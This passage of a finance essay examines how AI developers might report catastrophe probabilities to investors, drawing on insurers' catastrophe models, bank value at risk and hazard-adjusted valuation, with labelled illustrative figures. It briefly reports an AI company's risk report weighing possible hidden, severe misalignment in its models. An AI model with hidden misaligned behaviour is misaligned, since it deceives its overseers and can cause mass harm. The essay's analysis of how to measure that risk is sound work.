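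The numbers come from a catastrophe model, which replaces a short history with a very long imaginary one:

1. The model generates many thousands of possible storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly frequency. Modellers fit these to past storms and to the physics of how storms form.
2. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every insured building.
3. It estimates the damage from the building's construction and the cost of repairs.
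4. It applies the terms of the policies and the reinsurance to get the insurer's own loss.
5. It ranks the results. In 10,000 simulated years, the loss ranked 100th is the 1-in-100 figure, and the loss ranked 40th is the 1-in-250 figure.

AXIS Capital buys its model from a vendor and adds its own judgement, including an allowance for disasters that the model does not cover. It warns that a real event may look nothing like any of the simulated ones. Its estimated 100-year loss for the Southeast rose 41% in a year, from $160 million to $225 million. Such an estimate can rise because the danger has grown, but also because the insurer has sold more policies, bought less reinsurance or received a new version of the model. An AI developer whose published probability of catastrophe doubled would likewise need to explain how much of the change came from the danger and how much from the method.

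Worst-case losses from separate risks usually can't be added to get the worst-case total. *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025), from the catastrophe modeler Verisk, puts the world's insured losses at $152 billion in an average year and $425 billion at the 100-year level. The 100-year losses for its five regions sum to $605 billion, which is more than the global figure because the regions rarely have their worst years together. Similarly, an investor should not add a developer's worst-case loss from cyberattacks to its worst-case loss from biological weapons unless the same failure would cause both. The average is the better figure for calculating an expected loss, but AXIS Capital's table doesn't include it.

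Although insurers have excellent data, the table also leaves out some of the disasters that cost them most. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* attributes the industry's 2025 losses mainly to "secondary perils", estimating that severe American thunderstorms cost $50 billion and the California wildfires $40 billion. The table's four rows include neither type of disaster. *Calculation of Catastrophe Risk Charge RCAT* (2025), from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, sets the capital that insurers must hold against hurricanes and earthquakes, but still collects wildfire and thunderstorm losses for information only.

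### The usual return periods would miss the risk

An AI developer whose only catastrophic risk was a 0.3% annual chance of an event that would cost it $15 billion could report a loss of zero if it adopted the insurers' format unchanged.

| Return period | Chance of a larger loss | Loss the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (95% confidence) | 5% | Zero |
| 100 years | 1% | Zero |
| 250 years | 0.4% | Zero |
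| 500 years | 0.2% | $15 billion |

The NAIC asks insurers for their 50-, 100-, 250- and 500-year losses, but uses only the 100-year loss to calculate the capital charge. An event with a 0.3% annual chance happens about once in 333 years, so it would appear only in the 500-year row. The SEC's minimum confidence level of 95% would be even worse, since a company with a 4.9% annual chance of ruin could truthfully publish a value at risk of zero.

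A developer could avoid this problem by using the same distribution to report the probability of exceeding a fixed loss, such as $10 billion, instead of fixing the probability and reporting the loss as an insurer does. It then could not hide the event by choosing a convenient return period. It could still hide the event by setting the loss threshold too high, but reporting several thresholds would make that harder.

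AXIS Capital's treatment of deliberate attacks is a closer guide for an AI company than its treatment of hurricanes. It says that man-made catastrophes, including terrorism and cyberattacks, are harder to model because it is harder to make assumptions about their frequency and intensity, and it gives no return-period losses for them alongside those for natural catastrophes. For terrorism, it estimates the damage, deaths and injuries from an attack of a predefined size, partly on a "deterministic" basis, which means calculating the loss from a chosen attack without estimating its likelihood. So even an insurer relies partly on something like a sensitivity table when it has little data on frequency.

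### Climate scenarios

Companies already use tables without probabilities for climate change, a danger that unfolds over decades. In climate scenario analysis, a company describes a few possible futures and works out how each would affect its business. For example, governments might tax carbon heavily in one scenario, and do little in another while the world warms by 3°C. The scenarios are meant to be plausible, and the company usually doesn't say which it expects.

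The main international standard on climate disclosure is IFRS S2, which the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023. It requires companies to use scenario analysis to assess how well their strategy would cope with climate change, but lets those with fewer skills or resources use a simpler method, including a description in words. Each country decides whether to make the standard compulsory. In the United States, the SEC adopted rules in 2024 under which some companies that already used scenario analysis would have had to describe it. The SEC suspended the rules during a court challenge and proposed withdrawing them in 2026.

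This format suits industry-wide AI risk better than the risk from one developer's models. A single oil company has little effect on how much the world warms, so investors mainly want to know how it would fare at each level of warming. An AI developer could similarly disclose how it would fare if a rival's model caused a catastrophe and governments restricted every developer. But investors would also want to know how likely the developer's own models are to cause one.

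### Whether investors learn anything from the tables

When oil prices jump, investors who disagree about what this means for a company trade its shares with one another. In *The effect of mandated market risk disclosures on trading volume sensitivity*, Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues (2002) reasoned that if Item 305 disclosures made a company's exposure clearer, investors would disagree less and trade less. After companies published the disclosures, trading volume in their shares did become less sensitive to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices, even allowing for other influences on volume.

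The evidence is strongest for commodities. An earlier version of the research, *Do SEC Disclosures Reduce Investors' Disagreements About Firms*, found a consistent decline for companies exposed to commodity prices and only limited evidence elsewhere. Volume measures whether investors agree, and they could all agree on a wrong number. Written warnings seem to work differently, because trading and price swings tend to increase after annual reports that expand a company's descriptions of risk.

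Researchers can check value at risk more directly, because banks later report what they earned. Philippe Jorion studied eight large American banks from 1994 to 2000 and found that their published value at risk predicted how much their trading income would vary. Liu, Ryan and Tan (2004) extended this work to a larger sample in *How Banks’ Value-at-Risk Disclosures Predict their Total and Priced Risk*.

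It is less clear that such figures help investors choose between banks. Hirtle, in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk*, examined the capital that banks must hold against trading losses, which regulators calculate largely from value at risk. Changes in a bank's figure strongly predicted changes in the volatility of its trading revenue, but differences between banks' figures gave little information beyond the size of their trading accounts. If AI developers' estimates behaved similarly, investors would learn more from one company's estimate rising from 0.1% to 0.3% than from one company reporting 0.1% and another 0.3%.

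Banks' figures are also biased, in both directions. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. At 99% confidence, losses should have exceeded value at risk on about 74 of those days, but did so on only two. The banks had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. The researchers attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks underestimating how often gains in one business offset losses in another. Pérignon and Daniel Smith later found that banks in several countries were disclosing more about value at risk over time, but the quality of the figures was not improving.

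When a bank is in trouble, the bias reverses and the bank understates its risk. Begley reports in *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk* that after a bank's equity falls, its losses exceed the risk levels it reported substantially more often in the following quarter. Reporting lower risk lets a bank hold less capital, which it values most when capital is short. The under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, so the figures were least informative when investors most needed them. According to CFA Institute (2018), the main sample covered 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013.

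A developer might overstate the probability of catastrophe to protect itself against the accusation that it hid the danger, or understate it to help sell shares, especially when it is running out of money. But researchers caught the banks only because they had thousands of daily results to compare with the forecasts. With a 0.3% annual chance of catastrophe, one company would need about 25,000 years to accumulate 74 expected events, the number researchers had for the Canadian banks.

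### Four differences from interest rates and hurricanes

| | Interest rates | Florida hurricanes | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | Daily prices over decades | Storm records since 1851 | No events |
| Market price | Bonds and options | Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds | None |
| Hedge | Swaps and other derivatives | Reinsurance | Little or none |
| Who changes the probability | Central banks and markets | Hardly anyone in the short run | The developer, its rivals, attackers and governments |

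The lack of past catastrophes makes the loss hard to estimate, as well as the probability. A bank has some basis for its 40% because it has seen depositors respond to dozens of rate changes, but no developer has seen how customers, courts and regulators respond after its model helps to kill a thousand people. A developer that published a sensitivity table would not have to guess the probability, but it would still have to guess those responses.

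A bank's interest-rate table leaves out the probability of each rate change, but investors can get it from market prices. They can get a similar probability for hurricanes from the price of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. There is no equivalent price for AI catastrophe.

The third difference is that a probability of AI catastrophe is harder to act on. A bank that finds the loss in the −200 row of its table too large can enter an interest-rate swap, a contract that would pay it if rates fell. An insurer can buy more reinsurance, and next year's table will show the effect. But insurers may be unwilling to cover an AI developer's worst losses, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. A developer's shareholders can still reduce their exposure by selling shares or owning many other companies, though diversification would not help much in a catastrophe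 that hurt the whole economy.

The most important difference is that a developer's probability of catastrophe is partly a measure of its own conduct, because the developer chooses which models to release and how much to spend on safeguards. A bank chooses how exposed it is to interest rates but cannot set them, so a rise in rates is not evidence of how well the bank is managed. If a developer's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, shareholders will reasonably ask why the company went ahead. Its managers therefore have a motive to keep the figure low that a bank's managers don't have when they calculate the effect of a two-point rise in rates.

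Unlike a bank facing a rate rise, an AI company can reduce the chance of the loss it estimates, which makes the figure more valuable. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.5% annual chance of a $15 billion loss, and finds that delaying a release by three months to improve its safeguards would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The delay would save $45 million a year in expected losses, which the company can compare with the revenue it would give up.

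Human attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to information. A table showing exactly which attack would hurt a developer most, and which safeguard protects against it, might help someone plan an attack. A developer could group similar attacks into a single row, but this would make the calculation harder for investors to check.

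## How a probability of catastrophe changes what a share is worth

Most of the earnings that investors pay for are years away, so a table of next year's losses would leave out most of the damage from an event that ended a developer's business. Investors would have to value the company with and without the possibility of catastrophe. The usual method is discounted cash flow. An analyst forecasts the cash the company will generate for its owners in each future year, uses a discount rate to convert each amount to its value today, and adds up the results. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today.

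These forecasts normally assume that the company survives. In *Valuing Equity in Firms in Distress*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran points out that this assumption matters most in the terminal value, which covers all the years after the detailed forecast and usually assumes that cash flow grows forever. To allow for catastrophe, the analyst can multiply each year's cash flow by the probability that the company still exists that year.

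### Adding an annual hazard to the formula

Let *C* be next year's cash flow if no catastrophe happens, *g* its yearly growth, *r* the discount rate and *h* the annual hazard of a catastrophe that ends all cash flow.

1. The company gets through next year with probability 1 − *h*, so next year's cash is worth *C*(1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*) today.
2. The year after, the cash flow is larger by a factor of 1 + *g*, but the company has to survive another year and investors have to wait another year. Each year's value is therefore the previous year's multiplied by *k* = (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*).
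3. If *k* is less than 1, an endless series of this kind adds up to its first term divided by 1 − *k*.
4. Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by 1 + *r* gives *C*(1 − *h*)/[(1 + *r*) − (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*)], which simplifies to:

Value = *C*(1 − *h*) / (*r* − *g* + *h*(1 + *g*))

An invented company with *C* = $60 billion, *r* = 10% and *g* = 4% would have a value without the hazard close to what investors were paying for Anthropic in November 2026. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic's proposed price range implied a value between $968 billion and $1.405 trillion, depending on which shares the reader counted.

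| Annual hazard (illustration) | Value of the company | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 billion | |
| 0.01% | $998 billion | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | $982 billion | 1.8% |
| 0.3% | $948 billion | 5.2% |
| 1% | $844 billion | 15.6% |

A 0.1% chance of losing $1,000 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion for one year. The company's value falls by $18 billion because its owners face the same chance in every later year too. For small hazards, the percentage fall is roughly the hazard multiplied by (1 + *r*)/(*r* − *g*), which is about 18 here but would be 11 for a company that wasn't growing and 37 for one growing at 7% a year forever. AI developers' shares are unusually sensitive to this kind of risk because so much of their value depends on distant growth.

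The formula also assumes that the hazard is permanent. Someone might instead think that the danger is concentrated in the next decade, after which people either have the technology under control or don't. If the hazard is 1% a year for ten years and then zero, the company is worth about $924 billion, compared with $844 billion under a permanent hazard, so the fall in value is about half as large. If a company published an annual figure without saying how long it expected the figure to last, investors wouldn't know which of these values to use.

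At a hazard of 0.1% a year, an investor faces a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens in ten years and a 1% chance that the shares become worthless, rather than a certain 1.8% fall. In an interview about SpaceX, published as excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, Damodaran recommended replacing a single valuation with a distribution of possible values, partly to show how wrong the analyst could be. A catastrophe would appear in that distribution as a small, separate cluster at or near zero.

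### Catastrophes that the company survives

Suppose a catastrophe does not destroy the company but permanently removes a fraction *L* of its cash flow. A hazard of *h* then multiplies expected cash flow by 1 − *hL* each year, so the same formula works with *hL* in place of *h*. This version allows for more than one catastrophe.

| Annual hazard (illustration, values in $ billion) | 10% of value lost | 50% of value lost | 100% of value lost |
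|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 999.8 | 999 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 998 | 991 | 982 |
| 0.3% | 995 | 973 | 948 |
| 1% | 982 | 916 | 844 |
| 5% | 916 | 680 | 509 |

A 1% annual chance of losing a tenth of the company costs shareholders as much as a 0.1% chance of losing all of it. A 1% chance of losing half costs them $84 billion, more than the $52 billion for a 0.3% chance of losing all of it. A company that published only the probability of its own destruction could therefore leave out the larger risk.

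The columns look more separate than they are, because an AI developer commits to buying computing power years ahead. In February 2026 Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic could not simply buy $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could stop the company from going bankrupt (quoted in the investment newsletter *The Average of Zero and Infinity is*, The Blind Squirrel, 2026). Amodei was talking about slow growth, but a catastrophe that drove away a fifth of customers would have the same effect on a company that had bought that much computing, moving it from near the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

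### One year's earnings, by size of incident

To choose a column, investors would need to know how an incident would cost a company money. An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, listed the main ways in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. A developer could give each its own line and, as the banks do, show the effect of a change without forecasting whether it will happen. The company below expects to earn $60 billion in a year without incidents.

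| Illustration (invented figures, $ billion) | $1 billion of damage | $10 billion of damage | $100 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability to victims | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Lost sales | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Shutdown of the main model | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Regulation and security | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total cost | 2 | 15 | 88 |
| Earnings for the year | 58 | 45 | −28 |

The first line assumes that the company pays half of the damage through court judgments and settlements. The third assumes that a government suspends the main model for 30 days after the middle incident and 180 days after the largest, which costs the company $100 million a day. This figure is the model's full daily revenue, not its profit, because the company still has to pay for the computing power it has reserved. "Lost sales" includes only customers who leave for other reasons, so that the table doesn't count the suspension twice.

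If the three incidents had annual probabilities of 2%, 0.3% and 0.02%, their expected annual costs would be $40 million, $45 million and about $18 million. The total is less than 0.2% of a year's earnings, so a reader might conclude that the risk hardly matters.

But some of these costs continue. If the lost customers never come back after the $10 billion incident and the new rules stay in force, those two lines cost $7 billion in the first year and grow with the business, so they are worth $7 billion ÷ 0.06, or $117 billion, today. Adding about $7 billion for the two one-off costs gives $124 billion, which is an eighth of the company's value, even though the incident reduced one year's earnings by a quarter. The earnings table is easier to check, since much of it comes from contracts and sales records, but it needs a note on which lines are permanent.

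Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that an operational failure like CrowdStrike's was a more realistic template for an AI accident than doomsday. In July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares lost roughly a third of their value in just over two weeks and had recovered within a year. The comparison seems right for the first column of the earnings table, but it is a poor guide to the third, because CrowdStrike's customers mostly lost working time and no government had a reason to order its product off the market.

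### Damodaran's probability of failure

Professional valuations already have a place for this kind of risk. Damodaran told CFA Institute that he concentrates on six variables for a young company, the last of which is the likelihood that it fails. He values the company as if it will survive and then adjusts the result:

Value = (1 − *p*) × value if it survives + *p* × value if it fails

If a company would be worth $1,000 billion if it survives and half that in a forced sale if it fails, a 10% probability of failure reduces its value to $950 billion. This probability, *p*, covers the foreseeable future rather than a single year. In the earlier illustration, a permanent annual risk of total loss of about 0.29% would also reduce the value by $50 billion.

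Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, looked at how Damodaran has set this input over the years:

| Company | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Uber, before its public offering | 5% |
| Lyft, Airbnb and Zomato, before theirs | 10% each |
| WeWork, before its planned offering | 20% |
| Tesla | 20% in June 2019, 10% in early 2020, zero in November 2021 |
| SpaceX | Zero in April and June 2026 |

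Damodaran set Tesla's probability of failure at zero only when the company was making money and had more cash than debt due. He started SpaceX at zero, although its prospectus said that it might need to raise more capital. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that each percentage point of failure probability would have cut the value of SpaceX's operating assets by about $6.1 billion, assuming that a failure destroys half of their value. Even the 10% that Damodaran used for Airbnb would have lowered his SpaceX valuation of around $1.3 trillion by only about 5%. His inconsistent treatment of the companies therefore doesn't explain why he and the market disagreed about SpaceX, which was trading at about $2.7 trillion soon after its listing.

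Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion two days after it filed its prospectus. He assumed revenue of about $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital (his discount rate) of 9.74%. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), gives these inputs and the risks he named: a cyclical market for business AI, the computing commitments, the credit rating and changes in regulation. The report mentions no probability of failure and no catastrophe.

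*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) treats default as the danger to the company's survival. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars in future computing costs and has a bond rating of BB+, just below investment grade, but it had $114 billion in cash and expected about $100 billion more from the share sale. The risk of default also explains nearly every number in the table above. Damodaran's failure input has been a judgement about whether a company will run out of money, so an analyst who wanted to include mass harm would have to add it.

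The adjustment would be small compared with his other uncertainties. Applying Airbnb's 10% to $1.48 trillion, with half the value recovered, takes off about $74 billion. His estimates of Anthropic's 2036 revenue run from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Phalippou (2026) joked in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the difference between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably depends on whether the analyst assumes permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. That exaggerates the effect, at least at a 10% discount rate. But in the illustration above, lowering growth from 4% to 3.5% cuts the value by $77 billion, as much as a permanent hazard of 0.45% a year.

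### What shareholders don't pay for

The right-hand column of the value table stops at 100% because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims cannot claim more from them.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences for safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone is judgment-proof if they don't have enough money to pay for all the harm they cause. They ignore the part they can't pay for, so the threat of being sued doesn't make them as careful as they should be.

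Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion has a 0.2% annual chance of causing $5,000 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the shareholders only 0.1% of $1,000 billion, or $1 billion a year. Directors who cared only about shareholders would turn it down, and an accurate sensitivity table would support their decision.

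Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, since an insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge a careless company more. But Anthropic doubts that enough cover exists for the largest AI disasters. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors could buy the safeguard anyway. According to 金融界, Damodaran complained that this structure lets the company do almost anything it likes with investors' money, while its founders control 50.1% of the votes. That freedom could benefit possible victims of a disaster, depending on how the founders use it.

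### A rival's disaster, and danger as a selling point

A company can also lose its market because of something another company did. After the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently shut eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last ones in 2023. The government agreed in 2021 to pay the German utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

In the earlier example of a constant hazard, a developer faced a 0.31% annual chance of a catastrophe involving its own models, and a further 0.37% chance that a rival's catastrophe would lead to a general shutdown. If either event would end its cash flow for good, the first risk would reduce the company's value from $1,000 billion to $946 billion, and the second would reduce it further to $888 billion. The risk from rivals would account for more than half of the total loss.

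A company can also benefit from a rival's disaster. Airbus overtook Boeing as the largest maker of airliners in 2019, after regulators grounded the 737 Max. Business customers might similarly move to whichever AI developer looked safest. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, a report for the investment research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) lists safety and alignment training among the sources of Anthropic's competitive advantage. If Khan is right, Anthropic would gain more than most developers from an accident at a careless rival, but would also lose more if it had an accident itself.

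Some investors think danger is good for business. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Axios that if AI is an existential risk, companies and governments will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. For the invented company, a permanent 5.5% increase in cash flow would offset a 0.3% annual hazard of total loss. Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks could plausibly raise sales by that much. The argument works best for dangers that customers can buy protection from. It is weaker for a superintelligence that nobody controls, because it's hard to see what a customer such as a bank could buy to protect itself.

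The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some worry talk of catastrophe could lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares. If there were a 20% chance of the government taking a tenth of the company without paying, other shareholders' expected loss would be 2% of the company's value, slightly more than the loss from a permanent 0.1% hazard of destruction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said that the question of whether a company ends civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings.

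The best possible outcomes can outweigh all of this. The Blind Squirrel reports a saying among venture capitalists that "the average of zero and infinity is infinity", which they use to justify ever larger bets on AI. The newsletter objects that if one share has infinite value, nobody needs a second. It suggests replacing infinity with $120 trillion, about a year of the world's output. At that value, each tenth of a percentage point on the probability of that outcome still adds $120 billion to a company's expected value, before discounting. Catastrophe can't produce a result that absurd for shareholders, because they can't lose more than everything they have. But an AI powerful enough to earn $120 trillion may also be one of the most dangerous, so an investor who raises the probability of that payoff should probably raise the probability of catastrophe too.

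### Extinction, and counting the same hazard twice

On the day of Anthropic's filing, Ro wrote that existential risk alone was no reason to sell shares, because sellers would lose money if the catastrophe didn't come and would have more urgent concerns than their portfolios if it did. This argument holds only for extinction, which would make every share worthless. After a smaller catastrophe, such as a city losing its electricity for two months, people would still need their savings.

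Even a risk of extinction could reduce the value of some shares more than others. With a 1% chance of extinction each year and no change in the discount rate, the invented AI company loses 15.6% of its value, while a bakery chain whose earnings never grow loses 10%. Extinction would make both worthless on the same day, but the bakery loses less value because its owners would have received more of their money by then.

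The discount rate may already include this hazard, though. Analysts estimate the rate from market prices, usually by adding a premium for the risk of shares to the interest rate on government bonds. If investors already believe that something could wipe out every asset, they will demand higher returns, which raises *r*. Suppose the invented company has a total hazard of 0.5% a year, of which 0.2% is common to all assets and already included in the 10%. The analyst should then add only the other 0.3%, which gives a value of $948 billion. Adding the full 0.5% would count the common part twice and give $916 billion.

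Analysts can make the same mistake more crudely by raising the discount rate because AI seems dangerous and then adding a hazard too:

| Treatment of a 1% annual hazard (illustration) | Value |
|---|---|
| Add it as a hazard and keep *r* at 10% | $844 billion |
| Raise *r* to 11% and add no hazard | $857 billion |
| Do both | $739 billion |

Either of the first two is defensible, but doing both takes off more than $100 billion without justification. In lecture notes, Damodaran advises against putting failure risk in the discount rate. He explains elsewhere that methods for setting that rate suit risks that change continuously, such as economic growth. A new drug failing its trials, a government seizing a company and an AI catastrophe are all discrete events. Keeping the hazard separate also lets readers see it and substitute their own.

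### Whether markets price the danger

Whether *r* already includes a hazard depends on what investors believe, and economists have tried to infer those beliefs from prices. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), the economist Robert Barro argued that fear of disasters explains why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds, a long-standing puzzle. Shares do badly in disasters, just when people most need the money, so investors will hold them only if they usually earn high returns. Barro counted events such as wars and depressions in which output per person fell by at least 15%. He estimated that the chance of one was about 1.7% a year and that the average fall was 29%.

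The expected losses above are too small for a catastrophe that impoverishes everyone, because an extra dollar is worth more when people can consume less. In Barro's main calculation, its value is inversely proportional to the fourth power of consumption. If consumption falls to 71% of its previous level, an extra dollar is worth about 3.9 times as much (1/0.71⁴). An investor would then treat a 0.1% annual hazard of total loss almost like a 0.4% one, and the invented company would be worth about $932 billion instead of $982 billion. A $10 billion incident needs no such adjustment because it would hardly affect most people's consumption.

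Barro studied past disasters. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used interest rates to look for signs that investors expect a future one caused by AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, so either belief should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. As a rough guide, a lender with a 1% chance each year of not being alive to collect would want about one percentage point more in annual interest. The three economists found that countries where people expected faster growth tended to have higher long-term real rates. In early 2023 they judged American rates too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI, safe or otherwise, within about 30 years.

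That was before most of the progress that led to the 2026 share sales, and the inference was always weaker for small probabilities. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction would raise interest rates by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves them. The method has since become harder to use, because AI companies are now borrowing and spending enough on data centres to push rates up by themselves. As with prediction markets, traders also have little to gain from correcting prices that ignore extinction.

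Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined shorter periods in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), measuring American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either came to expect slower growth in consumption or came to think that extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an economy of unlimited plenty, were less likely.

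Fear of a disaster that people survive, like Barro's, makes them save more and buy safe bonds, which lowers yields, while fear of extinction raises yields. If investors fear both, yields might hardly move, so steady yields aren't good evidence that investors think AI is safe.

Share prices are also hard to interpret, because a rise in an AI developer's share price might reflect growing fear of the AI it makes. In *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), the economist Andrew Chen suggests that AI shares could be expensive partly because they serve as insurance. If AI takes most people's wages but makes its owners rich, someone who fears that future has a good reason to own AI shares.

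Option prices could at least give an upper limit on the probability for one company. A put option lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays off if the share collapses, and a combination of puts can pay roughly a fixed sum after a fall of a chosen size. If a contract that paid $100 after an 80% fall within a year cost $2, investors would be putting the chance of such a fall at no more than about 2%, and probably lower, since people pay extra for insurance. But the contract would also pay if the company ran out of money, which may be a much more likely cause of collapse for a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

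## How the number would be reported and who could check it

Since market prices can't isolate the probability of catastrophe, investors would depend on the figure the developer reports. A figure such as 0.3% would be of little use to them unless they also knew what event it referred to, how it was estimated, how far the estimators disagreed and why it had changed since last year.

| Part of the disclosure | Illustration (invented figures) |
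|---|---|
| Event | Our models materially contribute to a single incident in 2028 that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $10 billion of property damage |
| Central figure | 0.3%, the mean of the panel's estimates |
| Range | 0.02% to 0.2% for the middle half of the panel, 0.005% to 3% for all of it |
| Method and panel | 20 people, six of them employees, who read our risk model and test results before estimating |
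| Dissent | One member said 3%, expecting a determined attacker to get past every safeguard we have |
| Date | Evidence up to 30 November 2027 |
| Change | Up from 0.2%: new model +0.15 points, better safeguards −0.08, different panel +0.03 |

The central figure here, the panel's mean, lies outside the middle half of the estimates because the member who said 3% accounts for half of it. Without that member, the mean would be about 0.16%. Investors shown only the mean would not learn how unusual that member's view is, and the range of the middle half would leave the view out entirely. The company should therefore publish the dissenter's reasons as well as the number.

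The company should date the evidence separately from the report, because the evidence can be older. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while".

The last row separates changes in the danger from changes in the measurement. Anthropic's August report contained both. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also became more pessimistic about the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content. That danger already existed before the company discovered the gap. Anthropic also reworded two of the thresholds it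 uses to judge risk. A company could measure the effect of a new panel by asking it to estimate last year's risk from last year's evidence.

### How readers interpret "very low"

Anthropic states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its case on misalignment in the August report rests on eight claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across many situations is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment does exist, the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm.

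The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. If Anthropic meant the same, and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and nobody mitigates the harm could be as high as 4%. If "very unlikely" instead means one in a thousand, the chance is 0.04%.

A company could publish its own table converting words into probabilities, but readers may not follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they took the words in sentences from IPCC reports to mean. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), people's answers matched the IPCC's table poorly, and showing them the table helped only slightly. People also took words for low probabilities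 to mean higher ones, so a company that wrote "very unlikely" to reassure investors might alarm them more than the number would. In a later study covering 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues got better results by printing the numerical range next to the word in each sentence.

Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high by a forecaster's standards. An AI safety team that worries about extinction might similarly call a 1% risk "low" because it had feared 20%. The severity of the outcome also affects how people read such words, according to *Verbal probabilities*.

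Standard scales wouldn't solve the problem for rare events, even if everyone understood them. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of EFSA, the IPCC and NATO. The lowest step runs from 0% to 1% on the EFSA and IPCC scales, and covers everything below 10% on NATO's. The IPCC would call a hazard of 0.01% and one of 1% both "exceptionally unlikely", but the invented AI company valued earlier was worth $998 billion with a permanent annual hazard of 0.01% and $844 billion with one of 1%.

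Terms such as "low" can help readers track one author's estimates over time. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises reviews suggesting that each person uses a term fairly consistently, though different people mean different things by it. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is therefore informative if the same people chose both words. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's claims on misalignment supported "very low", and that it chose "low" because it was unsure of those claims. The word combines a probability with the company's confidence in that probability. A central figure and a range would show the two separately.

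A range as wide as 0.005% to 3% is very unlikely to look more precise than the evidence allows, a concern that often leads organisations to use words instead of numbers.

### What a clean record proves

Investors cannot check the figure by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Assume that every developer has the same annual hazard *h*, that it never changes and that each year is independent. The chance of *n* company-years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *h*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the largest hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record:

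(1 − *h*)^*n* = 0.05, so *h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Company-years without a catastrophe | Highest annual hazard consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Five years without a catastrophe at each of five developers could rule out only a hazard above 11%, which almost nobody has proposed for a single company. Ten developers would need 300 such years to support a figure of 0.1%, and most of that record would concern models no longer in use. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem, and it is worst for a technology that changes every few months.

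Years without a catastrophe should change an investor's estimate of the risk very little. An investor might think a developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. After one year without a catastrophe, the investor should lower the probability of the 3% figure from 50% to 49.3%. After ten such years, it should still be 43%.

### What investors could check

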